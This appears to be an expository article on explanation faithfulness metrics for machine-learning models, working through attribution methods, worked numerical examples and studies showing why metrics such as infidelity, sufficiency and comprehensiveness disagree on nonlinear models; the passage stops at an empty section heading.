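# Disagreement among explanation faithfulness metrics in nonlinear models

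## Feature attributions and how their faithfulness is measured

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input, such as a word, a patch of an image or a field on a loan form, a number for how much it contributed. Data scientists use attributions in fields such as medicine, finance and law, for models too complicated to read directly. Because a separate procedure produces the attribution after the fact, it can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the model's behaviour. A faithfulness metric measures this, usually by changing the input and observing the output. Researchers have proposed many such metrics, which often rank the same explanations in different orders.

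Suppose a bank rejects a loan application because of a model's output, and its letter to the applicant gives high debt as the reason. An auditor has to find out whether debt did push the output towards refusal, or whether the output depended on something else and debt is just a reason that nobody would question. The difference matters legally in the United States, where creditors must state the principal reasons for a refusal. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that without faithful explanations a creditor could disclose an innocuous reason when the actual basis was a protected characteristic.

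### Scores, attributions and baselines

The *score* is the single number that the model gives to the output being explained. For a classifier, it is either the probability of the predicted class or the logit, the unbounded number from which the classifier computes that probability. Write $s(x)$ for the score of an input $x$ with $d$ features. An *attribution* is a list of numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, one per feature. A *rationale* $R$ is a selected subset of the features, without numbers. For example, a letter that names only debt gives a rationale. People often make a rationale from an attribution by keeping the few features with the highest values.

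Measuring a feature's contribution usually requires removing the feature, but most models cannot accept an input with missing values. The *baseline* $b$ is the value, or the whole reference input, that replaces whatever is removed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices: all zeros, the average of the data, a random draw from the training set, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. For a loan application, the baseline might be the profile of a typical approved applicant. Any contribution attributed to the applicant's debt is always relative to the baseline.

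For example, an invented credit model has three features, and its score is the probability of refusal. An absent feature takes the typical approved applicant's value.

| Features at the refused applicant's own values | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.20 |
| Debt | 0.70 |
| Income | 0.30 |
| Credit history | 0.25 |
| Debt and income | 0.86 |
| Debt and credit history | 0.81 |
| Income and credit history | 0.41 |
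| All three (the real application) | 0.91 |

Three families of attribution method matter most here. *Gradient* methods measure how fast the score changes when one feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. They require little computation, but Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) observed in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that they show which changes would make a picture more or less of a car to the classifier, whereas people want to know what in the picture already counts as evidence of a car.

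*Integrated gradients* follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance the feature has travelled:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The resulting attributions add up to $s(x) - s(b)$, the whole difference that needs explaining.

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Here the features are the players. Each feature gets the change in score that follows from adding it, averaged over all the sets of other features that might already be present. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, give the formula, in which $v(S)$ is the value of the game when only the features in $S$ are present and $N$ is the set of all features:

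$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

If $v(S)$ is the score in the table above, debt gets 0.52, income 0.12 and credit history 0.07, which add up to the 0.71 difference in score between the baseline and the real application. The number of subsets doubles with every extra feature, so SHAP, the best-known family of tools built on this idea, mostly relies on approximations and shortcuts. One can also define "absent" in more than one way, either by putting in reference values regardless of the other features or by averaging over the values that tend to accompany the features still present. Sarpong and Commey note that these definitions agree only when the features are independent, which debt and income surely are not.

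### Disagreement among explanation methods

Different attribution methods often explain the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Twenty-two of them almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often encountered some form of disagreement. They mainly compared the top-ranked features, their order and their signs. One described a loan denial where one explanation showed bankruptcy contributing to the denial and another showed it counting against the denial. Almost nobody compared the raw numbers, because the methods do not use a common scale. LIME fits a simple linear model around the input and returns that model's coefficients, while SHAP returns shares of a probability.

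Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, across different types of model. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists online and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participant either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Disagreement between explanations doesn't prove that any particular one is wrong. Two methods with different baselines measure different things, and Sarpong and Commey trace much of the conflict to such unstated choices. Krishna and colleagues called for principled metrics that would let practitioners compare explanations, but disagreement among metrics undercuts that remedy. If two metrics rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, a data scientist who wants to use a metric to choose between the explanations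 must first choose between the metrics.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and plausibility is easy to mistake for faithfulness. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain et al., 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages supporting each answer, measures the two separately. Overlap between a model's rationale and the human markings is evidence of plausibility, but it does not establish that the model relied on those passages.

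Faithfulness and plausibility can differ widely in image classification. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, consider a network that has learned to detect cows by the grass around them. A heatmap (an attribution drawn over the picture) that highlights the grass is then faithful, though it looks like a mistake, and an outline of the cow would be unfaithful. Samek and colleagues make a related point about handwritten digits. The absence of a stroke on the left is part of the evidence that a digit is a 3, so a heatmap of the classifier's evidence should mark some of the blank background. Plausibility may even mislead the auditor. High debt is a convincing reason to refuse a loan whether or not the model used it, so asking loan officers whether the explanation makes sense would not expose a false one.

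### The metrics

All the metrics below compare the score of the original input with the scores of altered inputs. $x_{\setminus S}$ denotes the input with the features in $S$ removed or set to the baseline, and $x_{S}$ denotes the input with only those features kept.

**Deletion and insertion.** Petsiuk and colleagues remove pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and plot the score against the fraction removed. Insertion runs the other way and adds the same pixels, in the same order, to an empty or blurred canvas. With $S(t)$ for the top-ranked fraction $t$ of the pixels, the metrics are the areas under the two curves:

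$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 s\big(x_{\setminus S(t)}\big)\,dt, \qquad \text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 s\big(x_{S(t)}\big)\,dt .$$

If the top-ranked pixels matter, the score should drop early when they are deleted first and rise early when they are inserted first. A smaller area under the deletion curve is therefore better, as is a larger area under the insertion curve.

**Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC)**, also called region perturbation, is an older relative of deletion. It averages the drop in score over the first $L$ steps of removal, where $S_k$ holds the $k$ top-ranked regions:

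$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[s(x) - s(x_{\setminus S_k})\big].$$

A higher area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) indicates a more faithful explanation. Samek and colleagues replaced patches of 9 by 9 pixels with random noise over 100 steps, which covered 15.7% of each image, and averaged the result over 5,040 images from each of three collections. AOPC and the deletion metric rank the explanations of one input identically if they use the same steps and the same replacement, and both continue until the whole input has been replaced. In practice, researchers vary the steps, the replacement and the stopping point.

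**Comprehensiveness and sufficiency** apply to a rationale. DeYoung and colleagues delete the chosen words from a text and see how much the score falls, then keep only the chosen words and see how much it falls:

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_{R}).$$

Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction needs the rationale, and higher is better. Sufficiency tests whether the rationale alone is enough to support the prediction, and lower is better, despite the name. For attributions, DeYoung and colleagues average each metric over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words. Definitions vary between papers. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey that puts dozens of such formulas into one notation, defines comprehensiveness with an absolute value. A rationale whose removal raises the prediction's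 score therefore counts as good, whereas under the original formula it counts as bad.

**Faithfulness correlation**, from Bhatt and colleagues, draws many random subsets $S$ of a fixed size and compares the drop in score with the sum of the attributions in each subset:

$$\text{Faithfulness correlation} = \operatorname*{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; s(x) - s(x_{\setminus S})\Big).$$

Here corr is the Pearson correlation. It ranges from −1 to 1, where higher is better, and reaches 1 when the two quantities rise together along a straight line.

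**The faithfulness estimate** goes back to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, and involves removing one feature at a time:

$$\text{Faithfulness estimate} = \operatorname*{corr}_{i}\big(\phi_i,\; s(x) - s(x_{\setminus \{i\}})\big).$$

Higher values are again better. Subhash and colleagues call this metric "monotonic-decrease". They correlate the attributions with the remaining score and reverse the sign, which gives the same result because $s(x)$ is fixed.

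**Infidelity**, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats the attribution as a forecast. One draws a random perturbation $I$, subtracts it from the input, and compares the change in score that the attributions predict with the change that occurs:

$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

This is an average squared error, so lower is better.

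**Prediction gap on important features (PGI)** suits tables of numbers such as loan applications. One adds random noise to the $k$ top-ranked features, leaves the others alone, and takes the average size of the change in score, in either direction:

$$\text{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\,\lvert s(x) - s(x')\rvert\,\big].$$

The reported figure combines the results over a range of $k$, and higher is better.

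Every metric can be calculated for the invented credit model except PGI, which depends on how the score responds to noise. The table compares the Shapley attribution (debt 0.52, income 0.12, credit history 0.07) with a false one that swaps the values for debt and credit history. The rationale is the single top feature, the faithfulness correlation uses pairs of features, and the infidelity perturbations replace one feature at a time.

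| Metric | Better | Debt first | Credit history first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | lower | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Insertion | higher | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| AOPC | higher | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Comprehensiveness | higher | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Sufficiency | lower | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Faithfulness correlation | higher | 1.00 | −0.66 |
| Faithfulness estimate | higher | 1.00 | −0.66 |
| Infidelity | lower | 0.0004 | 0.14 |

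In this simple case, all eight metrics rank the true attribution first, but they do not all use the same information. Doubling every number in the debt-first attribution would leave the first seven rows unchanged but raise infidelity from 0.0004 to about 0.11. Five of those seven metrics use only the order of the features, and the other two are correlations, which ignore scale.

### Inputs unlike the training data

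An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike those in the model's training data. Training shapes a model's behaviour on the kind of input it contains, and the model's behaviour on other inputs may be more or less accidental. Removing features almost always creates out-of-distribution inputs. A photograph with a hundred squares of noise in it resembles no photograph in the training set, and a sentence without its five most informative words is usually ungrammatical. The problem is harder to see in tabular data. Replacing a heavily indebted applicant's debt with that of a typical approved applicant, while leaving the monthly repayments unchanged, describes a person who could not exist. If the score drops after features are removed, the cause may be the missing information, the strangeness of the input, or both.

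Petsiuk and colleagues found this problem while designing their metrics. Adding an oval patch of pixels to a plain grey canvas can lead the classifier to predict a balloon with high confidence, even though the test itself created the oval. They therefore started insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) similarly argues for deletion over insertion, because deletion starts from the real image and at first stays close to it, whereas insertion from a black canvas starts far from it. In the paper's tests on 1,000 photographs, insertion favoured spread-out heatmaps and deletion favoured sharp ones, so the choice of metric can determine which attribution method scores best.

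Data unlike the training set can degrade explanations as well as metrics. Samek and colleagues ran one scene classifier on two collections of photographs. On the collection that had supplied its training data, gradient heatmaps at first scored clearly better on AOPC than a random ordering of the image regions. On the other collection, they scored worse than random. Samek and colleagues interpreted this to mean that the gradients described the model's local slope in a part of the input space where training had not properly shaped it. Some researchers avoid altered inputs at test time by retraining the model without the features in question, but they are then testing a different model.

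### Rank correlation, reliability and validity

To say how far two metrics agree, researchers usually let each one rank the same explanations and compute the *rank correlation* of the two orderings. It is 1 when the orderings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. There are two common versions. For $n$ items without ties, with $r_i$ the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, Spearman's is

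$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Kendall's rank correlation is $\tau = (C - D)/(C + D)$, where $C$ counts the pairs of items that both metrics put in the same order and $D$ counts the pairs they put in opposite orders. If one metric ranks four methods 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, Spearman's correlation is 0.6 and Kendall's is 0.33, so values of the two coefficients are not interchangeable.

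A low correlation can have different causes, which two terms from psychological testing help distinguish. A metric has *reliability* if it gives consistent results, for example on a second run or on similar inputs. It has *validity* if it measures what it is meant to measure. Faithfulness correlation can lack reliability because Bhatt and colleagues compute it from a random sample of subsets. They warn that the estimate may be inaccurate because it leaves most subsets out, a problem that more samples would reduce. The balloon example shows a problem of validity. Even if a test that rewards an explanation for drawing ovals on a grey canvas returns the same score every time, that score is weak evidence of how the model treats real photographs.

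Two perfectly reliable metrics can also disagree because they measure different quantities. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish this from measurement error, since better estimation should bring two metrics together only if they estimate the same quantity. Otherwise, someone has to decide which quantity suits the purpose. The researchers think most of the disagreement among faithfulness metrics comes from measuring different quantities, and they group the metrics by the claim about the model that each one tests.

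## Why the metrics agree on additive models and part on others

All eight metrics ranked the true attribution first for the invented credit model, largely because its features hardly interact. Setting the applicant's debt to the baseline lowers the score by 0.50, and doing the same to income lowers it by 0.10. Setting both to the baseline lowers it by 0.66, close to the sum of 0.60. If the joint drop equaled the sum of the separate drops for every set of features, the model would be additive, and the metrics' agreement would follow from algebra.

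### The additive case

An additive model has a score of the form

$$s(x) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i(x_i),$$

where $c$ is a constant and each $g_i$ is a function of one feature. Write $\delta_i$ for the drop in score when feature $i$ alone goes to its baseline value, so that $\delta_i = g_i(x_i) - g_i(b_i)$. Removing a set $S$ changes only the terms that belong to $S$, which means that

$$s(x) - s(x_{\setminus S}) = \sum_{i \in S} \delta_i .$$

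In an additive model, if each feature's attribution is its single-feature drop, $\phi_i = \delta_i$, then the attributions of any set of removed features add up to exactly the drop from removing that set. Infidelity is then zero (with the perturbation $I$ equal to 1 for removed features and 0 for kept ones), and faithfulness correlation is 1, provided that the drops vary.

In an additive model, the comprehensiveness of a rationale $R$ is the sum of the drops inside $R$, and its sufficiency is the sum of the drops outside it. The two always add up to $s(x) - s(b)$. The $k$ features with the largest drops therefore have the highest comprehensiveness and the lowest sufficiency of any $k$ features. Since this holds at every $k$, ranking features by drop, largest first, is also optimal for deletion, insertion and AOPC.

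SHAP and integrated gradients also agree on additive models, where both must return $\delta_i$. Both methods divide the output's whole difference from the baseline among the features, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) points out that in a model without interactions they give each feature the attribution it would get on its own.

None of this requires the model to be linear. A term $g_i$ can curve, or jump when debt passes some threshold, and the derivation still holds. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) state their version of the result for linear models, proving that five attribution methods all match the drop for every subset of features only if the model is linear. But one of the five multiplies the gradient at the input by the input's value, which gives the right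 total only if the output changes linearly with the input. To rule out other models, their proof uses two features whose joint drop differs from the sum of their separate drops, which can't happen in an additive model.

Even on an additive model, the metrics agree only on the best explanation and can rank imperfect ones in opposite orders. Suppose removing each of three features on its own lowers the model's output by 3, 2 and 1. The attribution (6, 4, 2) has the right order but the wrong scale, while (2.4, 2.5, 1) is close to the true values but reverses the top two features. With one feature removed at a time, infidelity (lower is better) is 4.67 for the first attribution and 0.20 for the second. Comprehensiveness of the top feature (higher is better) is 3 for the first and 2 for the second.

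### How a linear model can still produce disagreement

A model can be additive on one scale but not on another. For example, a classifier's logit might be −2 at the baseline and rise by 3 for each of two features. The logit is additive, but the probability, which is the sigmoid of the logit, is not. The probability is 0.98 with both features, 0.73 with either one and 0.12 with neither. Removing either feature alone lowers it by 0.25, but removing both lowers it by 0.86, so no attribution can have zero infidelity across both kinds of removal. Metrics that use only the order of the features are unaffected by the change of scale, because the sigmoid never reverses which of two sets produces the larger drop.

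The units of the attribution also matter. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The person invests \$100,000 in the first and \$1,000 in the second. Each dollar in the second investment adds about ten times as much to the prediction as a dollar in the first, but the first contributes \$105,000 in total and the second \$10,000. Both attributions are correct, and they rank the two features in opposite orders.

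Infidelity multiplies each attribution by the size of the perturbation, so it requires attributions per dollar. Multiplying a total contribution of 105,000 by a perturbation of 100,000 dollars would predict a change of more than ten billion. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) describes how to convert the metric for total contributions and recommends comparing the two kinds of attribution separately. PGI has a similar problem. When noise of the same size in dollars is added to each investment, the second moves the prediction further, so PGI favours ranking it first, while deletion to a zero baseline favours the opposite order.

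Changing the baseline can also reverse the order of the two investments. If the baseline is a saver with \$99,500 in the first investment and nothing in the second, the first contributes only \$525, while the second still contributes \$10,000. Subhash and colleagues warn that the choice of baseline significantly affects a metric's output, and in this example it does so even though the features don't interact.

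### Two features that interact

The smallest interactions involve two features. For example, one bank might refuse an applicant only if debt is high *and* credit history is short, while another refuses if either is true. The applicant being explained has both problems, and the baseline has neither. The score is 1 for refusal and 0 for approval.

| | Both problems needed (AND) | Either is enough (OR) |
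|---|---|---|
| Drop when one feature is removed | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the two single drops | 2 | 0 |
| Drop when both are removed | 1 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness of a one-feature rationale | 1 (best possible) | 0 (worst possible) |
| Sufficiency of a one-feature rationale | 1 (worst possible) | 0 (best possible) |

At the AND bank, removing either problem reverses the refusal, so each feature gets full credit and the drops add up to twice the effect. At the OR bank, removing one problem changes nothing because the other is still enough for a refusal. Both features therefore get zero credit, although the two problems together are the whole reason for the refusal.

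Comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank features 1 and 3 differently in a third bank, whose score is the average of an AND of features 1 and 2 and an OR of features 3 and 4. Removing feature 1 lowers the score by 0.5, while removing feature 3 doesn't change it, so feature 1 is the more comprehensive rationale. Feature 3 is the more sufficient one, because the score is 0.5 when only feature 3 is kept and 0 when only feature 1 is kept.

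Even under infidelity alone, the best attribution depends on the perturbations. Yeh and colleagues prove that it is the gradient if the perturbations are tiny changes to one feature, the drops in output from removing each feature if they remove one feature at a time, and the Shapley values if they remove sets of features with a particular weighting. For the AND bank, single removals give (1, 1) and the Shapley weighting gives (½, ½). If the three possible removals (either feature alone or both) are equally likely, the best attribution is (⅔, ⅔), but its infidelity is still 0.11 because two numbers cannot match all three drops. Ancona and colleagues explain that one number per feature leaves too few degrees of freedom to describe interactions.

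The baseline has a larger effect here than in the additive case. Sarpong and Commey work through the product $x_1x_2$, which behaves like an AND, at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients splits the credit equally when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives all of it to the second feature when the baseline is (1, 0), because only that feature changes. Sarpong and Commey consider both attributions valid, each for a different comparison.

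The mismatch is clearer with larger interactions. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies an AND of $d$ features and adds up the absolute difference between the score change and the summed attributions over all subsets. When features are inserted into an empty input, an attribution of zero for every feature is wrong only for the complete subset, so its total error is 1. When features are deleted from the full input, every non-empty deletion lowers the score by 1, and no attribution comes close to fitting them all. The paper computes the smallest possible deletion error for up to 20 features and finds roughly exponential growth. For an even number of features, the minimum is $\binom{d}{d/2} - 1$, which is 251 for ten features and 184,755 for twenty. The total grows mostly because there are more subsets, and the average error per subset falls slightly, from 0.25 to 0.18. The difference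 between the two tests is more informative than this growth, because the all-zero attribution is almost perfect under insertion but wrong about every non-empty deletion.

To fix this, You et al. attribute the score to groups of features. A single group containing all $d$ features, with a contribution of 1, has zero error in both tests. In the deletion test, a group counts as lost when any member is missing, and in the insertion test, it counts as present only when every member is there, so the grouping captures the interaction.

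The conflict also appears when metrics score whole orderings. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) define comprehensiveness as the average drop in the model's score as features are removed from the top of the ranking down, and sufficiency as the average drop from the bottom up. They searched every ordering of four features for the best values of both metrics in two small models. One model's score is 0.7 times an OR of features 1 and 2 plus 0.3 times an OR of features 3 and 4. The other uses AND in place of OR.

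| Model | Best comprehensiveness | Best sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.60 | 0.325 |
| AND | 0.925 | 0.65 |

In both the OR and AND models, no single ordering of the features gives the best value of both metrics. In the OR model, the best comprehensiveness requires ranking features 1 and 2 in the top two places, because the score drops only when both are removed. The best sufficiency requires ranking one feature from each pair at the top, because those two features are enough to keep the full score. In the AND model, these requirements are swapped. In the linear model $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$, however, ranking the features from largest to smallest coefficient gives the best value of both metrics, 0.75 for comprehensiveness and 0.50 for sufficiency.

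Edin and colleagues draw a different conclusion from these numbers, that a higher value for one model than for another need not mean its explanation is more faithful. A second linear model that relies mostly on one feature reaches 0.90 and 0.35 with an equally correct attribution.

Ancona and colleagues found a similar effect in a network trained to classify handwritten digits. They ranked pixels by integrated gradients and by the effect of removing each pixel alone, then removed the highest-ranked pixels one by one. The score fell faster at first under the single-removal ranking, but after about 20 pixels, integrated gradients had produced the larger drop. They suggest that several pixels in the middle of the image were unimportant individually but important together, much like the inputs to an OR.

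A wider test measured the correlation between the sum of the attributions in a subset of features and the drop in the model's score when that subset was removed. It used 100 random subsets of each size, on about a thousand inputs per dataset. For attributions computed by removing one feature at a time, the correlation was perfect for single features and fell steadily as the subsets grew, in every experiment. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods coincided and the correlation was close to its maximum at almost every size, which suggests that each word contributed almost independently. These results fit the algebra well, but removing more features also produces stranger inputs, so interactions may not explain the whole decline.

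### Four features and three different winners

Shanklin and colleagues constructed an example in which interactions are the only possible cause. There are four features, each present or absent, and the explained input has all four. Its score is 20. These are the other scores that matter:

| Features removed | Features kept | Score | Drop | Sum of single drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
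| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 3, 4 | 6 | 14 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 | 2, 3 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 and 3 | 1, 4 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 1, 2 | 1 | 19 | 3 |

Feature 1 dominates when features are removed one at a time. Features 3 and 4 look minor, with drops of 2 and 1, but removing both eliminates almost the entire score because they substitute for each other, like the two problems at the OR bank.

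We compare three attributions of the output: $\phi^{I} = (12, 3, 2, 1)$, $\phi^{S} = (2, 4, 3, 1)$ and $\phi^{C} = (2, 1, 4, 3)$. The perturbations for infidelity remove one feature at a time. The entries of $\phi^{I}$ are the resulting drops in output, so its infidelity is 0. $\phi^{S}$ differs from these drops by 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity, the mean of the squared differences, is $102/4 = 25.5$. $\phi^{C}$ differs by 10, 2, 2 and 2, which gives $112/4 = 28$.

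The other two metrics, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, use only the top two features of each attribution, which are {1, 2} for $\phi^{I}$, {2, 3} for $\phi^{S}$ and {3, 4} for $\phi^{C}$. Keeping only these pairs gives scores of 1, 7 and 6, so sufficiency is $20-1=19$, $20-7=13$ and $20-6=14$. Removing the same pairs gives scores of 6, 5 and 1, so comprehensiveness is $20-6=14$, $20-5=15$ and $20-1=19$.

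| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi^{I}$ | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| $\phi^{S}$ | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| $\phi^{C}$ | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution wins on one metric. The attribution with zero infidelity comes last on both of the others.

The model is otherwise ordinary. Its score is monotone, meaning that adding a feature never lowers it, so no feature counts for the output in one context and against it in another. Dividing the scores by 20 turns them into probabilities without changing any ranking. Shanklin and colleagues define the score directly on the combinations of four binary features, so altered inputs cannot fall outside a training set, and there is no sampling error for more computation to remove. Better baselines, retraining or larger samples would therefore not change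 the three winners. But the example was built to produce disagreement, so it proves only that disagreement is possible, and its drops are more extreme than those of many real models.

### Three choices inside every metric

Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness metric by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each one, and how to combine the judgements into a single number. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation $e$ is

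$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big],$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution of comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ is the rule for judging each comparison, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results. They rewrite eight published metrics in this form and sort them into three families. One of the eight, the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU), is the counterpart of PGI: it adds noise to the features outside the top $k$, and a small change in score is good.

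| Family | Metric | Comparisons | Judgement | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Random perturbations | Squared gap between predicted and actual change | Mean |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of one size removed | Attribution sum paired with drop | Correlation |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | Drop | Single value |
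| Dependence | AOPC | Top-ranked sets replaced | Drop | Mean |
| Dependence | PGI | Noise on top-ranked sets | Size of change | Mean |
| Retained support | Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | Drop | Single value |
| Retained support | Insertion | Top-ranked sets restored | Score | Mean |
| Retained support | PGU | Noise on all other features | Size of change | Mean |

*Correspondence* metrics treat the attribution as predictions of how the score will change. *Dependence* metrics test whether disturbing the chosen features changes the score. *Retained support* metrics test whether the chosen features are enough to maintain the score, or whether the score stays the same when only the other features change. The four-feature example has one metric from each family. On an additive model, the same explanation scores best on all three tests, because removing a set of features changes the score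 by exactly the amount the set contributes when kept. Interactions between features make those two amounts differ.

Metrics within one family can also disagree. AOPC and comprehensiveness apply the same measure to each altered input, but they use different altered inputs. PGI treats a rise in the model's score the same as a fall, so a feature that lowers the score for the predicted class can improve PGI and worsen comprehensiveness.

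Each rewritten version of a metric must rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original does. The choice of comparisons must not depend on the model's answers, and the judgement may use only the scores of the original and altered inputs. Shanklin and colleagues take the exact match as evidence that the metrics measure different quantities, and they trace the differences to the explanations themselves. A rationale can mean that the prediction depends on the chosen features or that those features are enough to produce it. An attribution can be a forecast of score changes, a ranking or a way to select a few features. Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of the explanation should determine which claim to test.

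The argument is convincing for the choice between removing features and keeping them, since the AND and OR banks show that these are separate facts about a model. It is weaker for the choice of baseline. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that a replacement value may be part of the claim or only part of the measuring procedure, depending on the setting. Their rewriting also reproduces each metric's faults. If a grey square distorts an image classifier's output, it distorts the rewritten deletion metric too. An exact match therefore cannot show how much of the disagreement on a trained network comes from different claims and how much from strange inputs.

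## Testing the metrics on decision trees whose explanations are known

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a trained network, so a poor result on a metric could mean a bad explanation or a bad metric. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tried to remove the first possibility by using decision trees, which people can read directly. They reason that an explanation taken straight from the tree is exactly correct, so a sound metric should give it a perfect value, and any other value reflects a flaw in the metric.

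*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) had already made a similar argument for using transparent models. When an explanation of an opaque model does badly, either the explanation or the model may be at fault, and only a ground truth taken from a transparent model can settle which. The paper also warns that this kind of ground truth has limits, several of which apply to the tree study.

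### The images, the trees and their explanations

Each node of a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold, and the result determines which node comes next, until the path ends at a leaf that holds the output. The trees in the study predicted a number from images of 128 by 128 pixels, or 16,384 features.

Each image contains circles, squares and crosses in random positions and sizes. With $c$, $q$ and $r$ for the counts of the three shapes, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the number to predict is

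$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}c\big) + \tfrac{1}{4}\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}q\big) + \tfrac{1}{6}\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}r\big),$$

which cannot exceed 11/12, or about 0.92.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used two sets of 52,000 images, one with black backgrounds and one with backgrounds taken from 5,640 pictures of textures. For each set, they trained one tree on 50,000 images and computed the metrics on the other 2,000. Removing pixels often means painting them black. On a black background the result still looks much like the other images, but a black patch on a texture produces an out-of-distribution input. They used the textured set to expose the effect of such inputs.

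Both trees predicted badly, with an average error of about 0.26. The researchers rightly consider this irrelevant, since an explanation can be faithful to a bad model.

To explain one image, they took the pixels that the tree compares on the path from its first node to the leaf and gave every other pixel zero. They weighted the path pixels by *impurity*, a measure of how mixed the training examples at a node are. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, a follow-up on the textured images, write out the formula. If $p_i$ is the share of the examples at node $t$ that belong to class $i$, the Gini impurity is

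$$I(t) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 .$$

A comparison's weight is the absolute difference between the impurity before and after it. A pixel that appears several times on the path gets the sum of its weights. The resulting explanation is a few scattered pixels, unlike the compact heatmaps that are usual for neural networks.

### The results

The four metrics were faithfulness correlation, the faithfulness estimate, infidelity and AOPC. The table gives means over the 2,000 images, with standard deviations in brackets.

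| Metric | Value the study treats as perfect | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 (0.30) | 0.30 (0.34) |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 (0.29) | 0.49 (0.35) |
| AOPC | 1 | 0.22 (0.18) | 0.23 (0.16) |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 (23.6) | 86.3 million |

No metric had a perfect average score. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four is reliable enough for real use and that out-of-distribution inputs make them worse. AOPC rose slightly and varied less on the textured images, although they write that all four metrics deteriorated there.

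The 2025 journal version of *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, in *Information Processing and Management*, adds linear models, on which faithfulness correlation and the faithfulness estimate both gave the perfect result that the algebra of additive models requires. A programming error is therefore an unlikely cause of the shortfall on trees. The journal version attributes the shortfall to the model's nonlinearity, but the move from linear models to trees also changes where the "true" explanation comes from. In a linear model, it comes from a pixel's coefficient and value, which give the exact drop in score when the pixel is set to zero. In a tree, it comes from impurity weights, which have no such connection to the score.

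### Values that no explanation could reach

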